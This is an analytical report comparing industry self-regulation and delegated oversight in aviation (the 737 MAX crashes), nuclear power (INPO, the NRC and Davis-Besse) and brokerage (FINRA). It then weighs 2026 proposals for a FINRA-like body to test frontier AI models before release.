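On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a faulty second-hand sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabiliser, which saved the aircraft. The captain left this step out of the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew flew the same jet. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

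An alert on the pilots' displays should have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing had known this since August 2017, and an authorised representative had accepted its plan to put off the repair until 2020.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals. Its engineers did not begin to question Boeing in detail about MCAS until January 2019. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the software from Boeing's safety assessment, but their report was still with FAA managers when a second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. A sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines jet failed shortly after take-off, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European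 Union and Canada had already done so.

### Information, authority and money

Boeing held most of the facts that could have prevented the crashes. At least four authorised representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to share that result, so a larger FAA office would have received the same incomplete documents. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives also had to try to solve problems within their own unit before taking them to the FAA, and to file a summary if they spoke to the agency's engineers.

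The representatives also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The evidence that this affected the MAX is mixed. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), whose office audits the FAA, found such pressure at Boeing while the MAX was being certified, but none of the cases directly involved work on that aircraft. The multinational team, however, heard of signs of pressure on representatives who were working on it.

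The FAA had the legal power to keep the decision on MCAS or reject the design, but its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents expected that safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much. The committee called this regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members dismissed as "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But in 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General also concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence.

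Lack of money is harder to blame directly. The multinational team thought that staff shortages "may have contributed" to the FAA's limited involvement, and that closer involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. Some of the FAA's engineers also had little experience. Yet the agency had enough staff to plan its own review of MCAS, and dropped it when Boeing's documents made the software look minor. A shortage of engineers probably made dropping the review more tempting, but it doesn't explain why Boeing's documents were so misleading.

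### The case for delegation

Delegation has a long and mostly good record. When the multinational team reported in 2019, the world had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than a decade. The team concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays involved. The record shows that a country can delegate heavily and still have very few crashes, but not that delegation made flying safer, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

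Replacing the delegates would also be expensive. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Elwell was defending the programme, so his estimate may be high. At that rate of $180,000 per employee, replacing Boeing's unit of 1,500 would cost about $270 million, while doubling the 45-person office that supervised it would cost about $8 million. The FAA could therefore have supervised Boeing much more closely without taking over all the certification work. It would still have had to find experienced engineers, a problem that governments also face when they recruit AI specialists.

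### The 2020 law and the door-plug accident

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA a say over whom manufacturers appoint to their ODA units, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with delegates. Manufacturers still pay the delegates who check their aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

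The inspector general issued 14 recommendations in February 2021. The FAA accepted them all and set target dates for completing 13 of them that ranged from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. Pressure on staff at Boeing continued, and a whistleblower report by the Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FAA was still investigating it. The report also noted that warnings from specialist engineers on the MAX and the 787 had gone unheeded.

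On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX mid-flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug during a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it in place. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision, and listed the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause.

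FAA inspectors, not Boeing, had certified that jet as fit to fly, because the agency had taken over the final approval of every finished MAX in 2019. By the time they approved it, cabin panels covered the place where the bolts should have been. A public inspector at the end of the production line could easily miss a mistake that someone watching the repair would have seen.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing's MAX production to 38 jets a month. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that weaknesses in the FAA's processes limited its ability to find and resolve production problems at Boeing, and made another 16 recommendations. In Boeing's May 2024 staff survey, only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

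### Boeing's authority today

Boeing has since regained the right to certify its finished jets, which the FAA had taken away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns at the final checks from September 2025, and that the agency handed them back entirely in July 2026. The FAA's reason was that both sets of inspectors had been reaching similar findings. This is reassuring about the final check, although inspectors may also agree because neither side can see a hidden fault. The FAA argues more persuasively that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, when the missing bolts were visible. By July 2026 it had also raised the production limit to 47 jets a month.

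In October 2026 the FAA certified the design of the MAX 10, the largest version, after years of delay. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, notes that this approval triggers safety requirements that Congress set in 2022 for the whole MAX fleet. These include an additional source of the sensor reading that MCAS depends on. The inspector general's office still lists as open its 2021 recommendation that the FAA update its rule for new technology in old designs.

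## American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Boeing's representatives checked their own employer's aircraft, but American nuclear operators check one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves and which no law required them to create. INPO is probably the best example of successful self-regulation in an industry where an accident could harm many people outside it. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

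### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency water, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. Nobody passed an effective warning on to Three Mile Island.

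The utilities founded INPO in 1979, the year of the accident. Its first leaders later told the NRC that by April and May many people in the industry had seen the need for a way to "help each other focus on safety". The Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, encouraged this approach. Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* quotes its conclusion that obeying government regulations would not be enough to guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards. The utilities also hoped that policing themselves would head off tighter federal rules.

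### How INPO works

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and pays for it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Between visits, INPO monitors operating data and circulates lessons from incidents among plants. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

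INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the chief executives meet in a closed session at an annual conference and see all the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive may find it easier to dismiss a regulator's complaint as red tape than to dismiss a low ranking from peers who run the same kind of plant better.

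Insurance adds a financial penalty, because insurers use INPO's standards in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a commentator very critical of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

INPO keeps its ratings and reports confidential. This probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, and it lets INPO criticise a member without helping opponents of nuclear power. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating, or whether INPO has repeated the same warning without result.

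### Hostages of each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees offers the best-known explanation of why the utilities accepted this oversight. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), he argues that Three Mile Island convinced them that a disaster at any plant would threaten them all, because the public judges the industry as a whole. The Fukushima accident of 2011 supports his argument. Although a Japanese company ran the plant, the accident stalled an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors.

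Nuclear operators inspect one another because an accident at any plant would hurt them all. Suppose it would cost each of 20 operators $2 billion in lost business. An operator deciding whether to pay for a repair counts only its own $2 billion, but the other 19 together stand to lose $38 billion, so they have far more reason to want the repair. None of them can order it alone, so they need a body that can inspect the plant and put pressure on its managers. The federal Price-Anderson Act adds to their shared risk. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to the compensation, up to a fixed amount per reactor.

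The operators' combined losses still do not include all of society's. If the accident in the example also did $100 billion of harm to people living nearby that the operators would not have to pay for, the club would have no direct financial reason to take that harm into account. Self-regulation based on shared fate therefore reduces the externality but does not remove it.

Rees also thought that INPO needed a public regulator behind it. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates why. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's president resigned in early 1988. The opinion of the company's peers carried weight, but the company changed its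 leadership only after the NRC had stopped it from selling the plant's electricity.

### What the safety record shows

In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had fewer than one. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of the maximum possible, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Emergency shutdowns are a reasonable safety indicator, because each one means something has gone wrong and stresses the equipment. Output is a less direct indicator, but a badly maintained plant can't run for long without stopping. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

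It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined and there are no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out, while operators gained experience and improved their training. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes, modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but the study also lacked a comparison group. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' staff "the bulk of the credit" and lists INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

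The absence of meltdowns is also weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979. If the true risk of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years would be only about 2%, so the record makes a risk that high unlikely. But if the risk were 1 in 4,000, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 1/4,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

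The record therefore can't show whether the fleet is as safe as it needs to be, or only lucky.

In the 1990s and 2000s, when some states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Many people feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. The sales allowed a better comparison, though it tests the effect of competition rather than of INPO. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the sold plants with how it changed at the plants that utilities kept, which removes the effect of any trend that both groups shared. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold plants relative to the others, even though the sold plants were generating more electricity.

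Hausman suggests that the profit motive was responsible. A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to run, so an owner that sells power at market prices loses a lot of money whenever the plant stops. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. A utility with regulated prices could often pass such costs on to its customers.

Later work casts some doubt on the size of the effect. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) measured emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered problems in the earlier research's data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether competition made the plants safer, but neither found that it made them more dangerous.

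Hausman does not present this as a case for leaving companies alone. The data cover small events, whose frequency may not track the risk of a catastrophe. The proposed mechanism also depends on a strict regulator, because an unsafe plant loses money mainly if the regulator will shut it down. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has less future profit to protect and may skip repairs.

### Responsible Care, a club without sanctions

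The chemical industry tried something similar with worse results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters that every member had to adopt. Chemical companies had as much reason as nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents, but at first the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalty for members that ignored the codes.

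In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the federal government's register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join. Once companies had joined, their plants improved more slowly than those of non-members.

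This doesn't prove that membership made companies worse. Members chose to join, and they may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. Companies also estimate and report their own emissions, and routine pollution is different from the risk of another Bhopal. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared reputation is enough. A member could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors.

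INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, they ran similar reactors, and it inspected their plants. A company that ignored INPO also risked higher insurance costs and an inspection by a regulator that could close its plant.

### Davis-Besse

Even with those advantages, both INPO and the NRC failed at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had given the unheeded warning in 1977. In March 2002, workers were repairing cracked nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when one tipped over. They found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid beside it. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, and water leaking from a crack had corroded through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining that was less than a third of an inch thick and had begun to bulge.

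The lining was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cooling water would have escaped if the lining had given way, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had then failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) notes that, by the NRC's own estimate, no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

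The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had plenty of warning, as the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* documents. Between November 1998 and May 1999, workers had to clean boric acid off the air coolers around the reactor 17 times. Filters that normally lasted a month sometimes clogged within a day, and a laboratory found fine particles of rust in them. Staff saw acid deposits on the reactor's lid during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000, but managers restarted the plant each time without a proper evaluation.

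In May 2001 an engineer from Davis-Besse gave a talk about an earlier acid leak at the plant, which had dissolved some nuts on a valve. One lesson was that red or brown deposits are a sign of serious corrosion, and the last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" Staff had recorded red deposits coming from the reactor lid in 2000.

FirstEnergy and its predecessors had also been cutting costs. Adjusted for inflation, the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60% between 1991 and 2001, and its engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123. In 1990 staff proposed cutting openings in the structure around the lid to make the lid easier to inspect and clean. Managers cancelled the project, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

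The NRC had inspectors stationed at the Davis-Besse plant, and one of them knew about the boric acid deposits on the reactor lid in 2000 but did not tell a supervisor. The agency considered the plant a "good performer" and therefore inspected it less, while its regional managers concentrated on plants with worse reputations. It had a procedure for inspecting a plant's defences against boric acid, but used it at only 15 reactors in ten years and cancelled it in September 2001 for lack of use.

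The industry's reviewers did no better. The task force found that some third-party reviews had noted the long history of leaks without connecting the symptoms. The task force does not name the reviewers, but INPO was visiting the plant throughout these years and did not prevent the damage. After the discovery, INPO wrote a frank confidential report, which somebody leaked to the *New York Times*. According to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002), INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. INPO diagnosed the failure well afterwards, but the public would not have seen the diagnosis without the leak.

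Two overseers offer much less protection if they share the same assumptions. Suppose each misses 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 10% will. In 1993 the industry and the NRC both concluded that staff would notice a leaking nozzle long before it did much damage to the reactor lid, and both expected acid on the hot lid to dry into harmless crystals. INPO's inspectors know nuclear plants well because they work in the industry, but that also makes them likely to share its beliefs.

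The NRC nearly caught the problem another way. After dangerous cracks were found at a different plant in 2001, the agency asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. The NRC had the legal power to shut the plant and drafted an order to do so, but then accepted 16 February as a compromise. Its inspector general later found that senior officials had held off partly to spare the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. GAO found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepts.

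### How the nuclear industry pays for the NRC

The companies the NRC regulates pay for most of its work. Congress approves the agency's budget each year, and the law requires the NRC to recover about 100% of it in fees, apart from certain exclusions. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the current figures.

| Item, fiscal year 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Total budget | 971.5 |
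| Excluded from fees | 152.6 |
| To recover in fees | 818.8 |
| of which charges for specific services | 188.2 |
| of which annual fees | 630.6 |

Licensees pay about 84% of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees, and taxpayers cover the rest. The costs excluded from fees include homeland security work, help for state regulators, fee discounts for small businesses and universities, and preparing the rules for new types of reactor. The fee total also reflects a small billing adjustment.

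The NRC bills companies by the hour for work on their own applications and inspections. It divides most of the remaining cost equally among the operating reactors, which comes to $5.554 million each for 95 reactors. If one reactor closed and the budget stayed the same, each of the others would owe about $59,000 more, so the NRC does not lose money by closing a plant.

This makes the decision on Davis-Besse more troubling, because the agency's income gave it no reason to protect FirstEnergy. A compulsory fee removes one kind of pressure, but officials may still sympathise with a company or fear its friends in Congress, which had often threatened to cut the NRC's budget. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Schaefer that the agency also needed to spend more time inspecting plants. The NRC had conceded that it neglected Davis-Besse partly because it was busy with other plants.

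The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hourly charges are hardest on companies trying to enter the industry. An established operator can pay from its electricity sales, while a start-up must pay for the review of its design years before it sells any electricity. Companies also pay for the extra hours if the NRC works slowly or asks unnecessary questions. The full rate in 2026 is $337 an hour, so a 50,000-hour review would cost almost $17 million. The NRC calculates the rate by adding its overheads to the pay of the staff who do the work, then dividing the total, $788.9 million, by the 2.34 million hours they are expected to spend on it.

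### The changes of 2024 to 2026

Congress reduced this burden with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have paid a lower rate that covers only the direct pay of reactor safety staff, not overheads. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) introduced this rate, which is now $154 an hour, so the same 50,000-hour review would cost $7.7 million. Taxpayers cover the overheads, at a cost of $19.4 million in 2026. Under the act, the fees also no longer cover the NRC's work on nuclear exports or some early site permits.

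The subsidy is a sensible use of public money if the aim is to let new companies compete without weakening the review. It changes who pays for the reviewers' time without reducing the hours they spend.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules, set fixed deadlines for its decisions and cap the fees that applicants pay. The caps took effect in August 2026, and the NRC plans a separate rule for the deadlines. Applicants now know the most that a review can cost them, as the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* explains. The NRC says that the caps will make it more efficient, but a reviewer close to the cap may also feel pressure to stop asking questions.

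The NRC budgeted for about 121 fewer people in direct safety and licensing work in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because staff left through the government's resignation programme. Its total budget still rose by $27.4 million, partly to pay for licensing advanced reactors and moving to another building. Its hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 because, with fewer staff, it had to spread its overheads over fewer working hours.

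The NRC is also cutting back on inspections of existing plants, which Nieh has defended by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is risky because INPO helped to create the culture with the backing of a strict regulator, and because Davis-Besse got into trouble while the NRC was inspecting it less on account of its good reputation. The NRC can still order a plant to close, but with fewer inspections it is less likely to know when it should.

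INPO's influence over the industry is weakening too. Camacho reported in April 2026 that of nine companies in an Energy Department programme to build advanced test reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. One start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework that INPO had developed around much larger reactors.

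A start-up may also feel that its future depends less on the rest of the industry. It has no fleet of profitable reactors to lose, and it may hope that the public will see its small, new design as different from older ones. If it had an accident, most of the commercial damage could fall on established operators, who would have had no chance to inspect it. Insurers may eventually push more start-ups to join INPO, since they rely on its standards when they set their terms, but many of the new designs exist only on paper, so there is nothing yet to insure.

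## FINRA and the proposals to copy it for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, who must join it to trade. It can put a company out of business, a stronger sanction than the embarrassment INPO can cause. In 2026 a law student, the head of Google DeepMind and, reportedly, the US Treasury secretary backed a similar body for frontier AI.

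### How FINRA works

FINRA is legally a private nonprofit corporation, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. More than 3,200 brokerage firms belong to FINRA. Industry fees fund its budget of about $1.3 billion, which Thomas notes is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA also spends money from the fines it collects, which critics see as a conflict of interest because it gains from imposing them.

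A broker that dislikes FINRA cannot take its fees elsewhere, because no other body can register it. (Companies that list their shares can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which are self-regulatory organisations with different rules.) But brokers can still try to influence FINRA as members.

FINRA's staff monitor and examine the firms and investigate suspected violations. Penalties include fines, compensation for customers, suspension and permanent bans. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

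FINRA also writes rules, on subjects from record-keeping to money laundering, but the SEC has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, although it rarely does (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

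### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 a scandal broke over dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents a share or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares lost an extra $125. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce some of its rules and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The SEC ordered 14 remedies, including giving outsiders a substantial share of the seats in NASD's governance. FINRA's board now has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

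*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), the best-known study of misconduct by brokers, draws on FINRA's public records. It found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. FINRA could have banned more of them, so its discipline looks mild. The study can't show that a government agency would have been stricter, because FINRA polices brokers across the whole country and there is no comparable group policed by a government agency instead.

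*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low. In his view, some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a fine of several million dollars from time to time than to comply. For example, a firm that pays $5 million every other year to avoid $10 million a year of compliance work saves an average of $7.5 million a year. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to find FINRA lax.

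The SEC has reviewed the arrangement several times and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. That conclusion deserves some weight, but the SEC is also judging its own supervision of FINRA, and it would probably have to take over much of FINRA's work if it decided otherwise.

### Who proposed what in 2026

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI in April. Under his plan, Congress would require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation, and would create an agency to supervise that organisation. The organisation would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry group to which every major American developer except xAI already belonged. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, for instance, its developer would have to run further safety tests before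 releasing it.

In June, Google published a framework with the same structure, which it called a "FARO" and which would also cover foreign models. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

That same month, the government gave developers a strong reason to want more predictable oversight. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it pressed OpenAI to change its Sol model before release. Both companies called the measures excessive, and the government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations.

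Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal proposal on 14 July. Developers would pay for a body that tests their most capable models, with help from government laboratories on matters of national security. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, passing them could become a condition of offering a model in the United States. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful.

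Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan and that Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the report, describes the funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role as unclear.

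Thomas published a more detailed design on 30 July, with some important changes.

| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Hassabis, July | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers, through fees | Computing providers, who pass the cost on to customers | Leading developers | Unclear |
| Who governs | One board seat per developer, plus independent directors | Elected industry members and a majority of independents | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | An independent body that reports to the SEC |
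| What it tests before release | Dangerous capabilities, with extra tests above a threshold | A set of safety tests for every covered model, including those for internal use | Safety and security, including cyber and biological threats | Unclear |
| Who can stop a release | The industry body, with the agency as a backstop | The industry body, subject to appeal; the agency can suspend released models | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not go on sale | Unclear |

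Other developers preferred different models. Anthropic's chief executive proposed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, and Altman proposed international governance modelled on nuclear power. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discuss on the *Lawfare Daily* podcast why the FINRA version appealed more to the Trump administration. One guest, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that it needs neither a larger federal bureaucracy nor a treaty.

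### The case for industry money

A regulator that tests frontier models has to compete with their developers for staff. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much. A private body could pay that salary. If it had a dozen members and hired 200 such engineers, their salaries would cost each member less than $17 million a year, a trivial sum for a company worth $1 trillion.

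Industry funding also means that the regulator doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote in Congress. It can commit to long projects, and a hostile legislature can't cut off its money. A private regulator should also be faster, because it can update a test as soon as new models make it obsolete, while a federal agency normally has to go through a long public procedure to change a binding rule.

A public agency can also be funded mostly by compulsory fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is, although Congress still sets its budget. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public agency high salaries, industry fees and faster procedures, but says it has never given one agency all three, whereas it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. The argument for a private body therefore depends mostly on what Congress is willing to do. If Congress were passing a law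 to create an AI regulator anyway, it could also raise salaries at a public agency.

Credit-rating agencies are a bad precedent for industry funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call this the closest analogy to developers paying their own evaluators. The analogy fits the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan best, since a developer could withdraw both its models and its money. A compulsory body would be safer because developers could not look for a more lenient one.

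To keep the industry's money away from the standards, Nguyen and colleagues would have neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe and developers pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the evaluations. Developers would also sign multi-year agreements tying their payments to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

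This division is attractive because the standards are probably the cheapest part to fund and the part companies would gain most from influencing. But it protects the evaluators only if someone other than the developers also decides which evaluators get work.

### A dozen members instead of 3,200

FINRA has thousands of members, so no single brokerage can dominate it. An AI body might have only a dozen members, several of them among the richest companies in the world. The members could agree to enforce the rules leniently against one another, and if two or three stopped cooperating, the body would have little left to regulate.

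Thomas replies that a small membership is also easier to watch, because a frontier developer can't hide among 11 others the way the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid among thousands of brokers. Thomas also expects developers to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because any rule burdens some of them more than others. That seems likely when a rule hurts one company, but much less likely when it delays every company's next model.

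The main protection in Thomas's July design is the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and the developers would elect the industry members, so no seat would belong to a particular company. But a new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group. This rule would probably produce independents whom the industry respects, as Thomas wants, but it would also let the companies block anyone they expect to be tough.

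On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board, so that industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff control enforcement decisions. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. Bureaucracy Times reports that FINRA is also applying separately for relief from the part of the 1996 order that governs its board. The board proposal was still before the SEC in late November. An AI body could make a similar request once the scandal or disaster that led to its safeguards was far enough in the past. Congress could make such a change harder by writing the independent majority into law.

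Nguyen and colleagues describe a slower route to the same result, "composition drift", in which the public members keep their seats but their interests change over the years until the board no longer puts the public first. Graham Steele would give self-regulation only a narrow role for a related reason. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), he warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

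### Barriers to small developers

Established companies could use the body's rules to keep out newcomers, much as Stigler would predict. Thomas does not think this is a serious danger, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance costs little by comparison. This argument is convincing for today's largest models, but less so for a company that has just crossed the membership threshold. It is also less convincing for delays, which can hurt a start-up more than fees do.

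Thomas would start with developers of models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market had reached by July 2026. Smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, so the supervising agency would update it and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas leaves this decision to the agency, not the members, because it determines who pays and who votes.

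Foreign companies and businesses that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have to follow the rules without having a vote. A business that wanted to use a Chinese open-weight model would have to make sure it passed the safety tests, because the Chinese developer would have no reason to do so. Thomas suggests the agency could test some of these models at public expense and keep a list of those it had cleared. Without such a list, many small businesses would probably buy from the companies that sit on the board.

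### Testing without a settled method

FINRA's examiners mostly check whether a firm has followed the rules for handling customers and money. An AI body would also have to judge whether a new product is dangerous, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at the federal standards agency NIST, says in the podcast with Klonick and colleagues that the Food and Drug Administration began with a mostly settled method for testing medicines, the randomised trial, whereas an AI body would have to "build the ruler and use it" at the same time.

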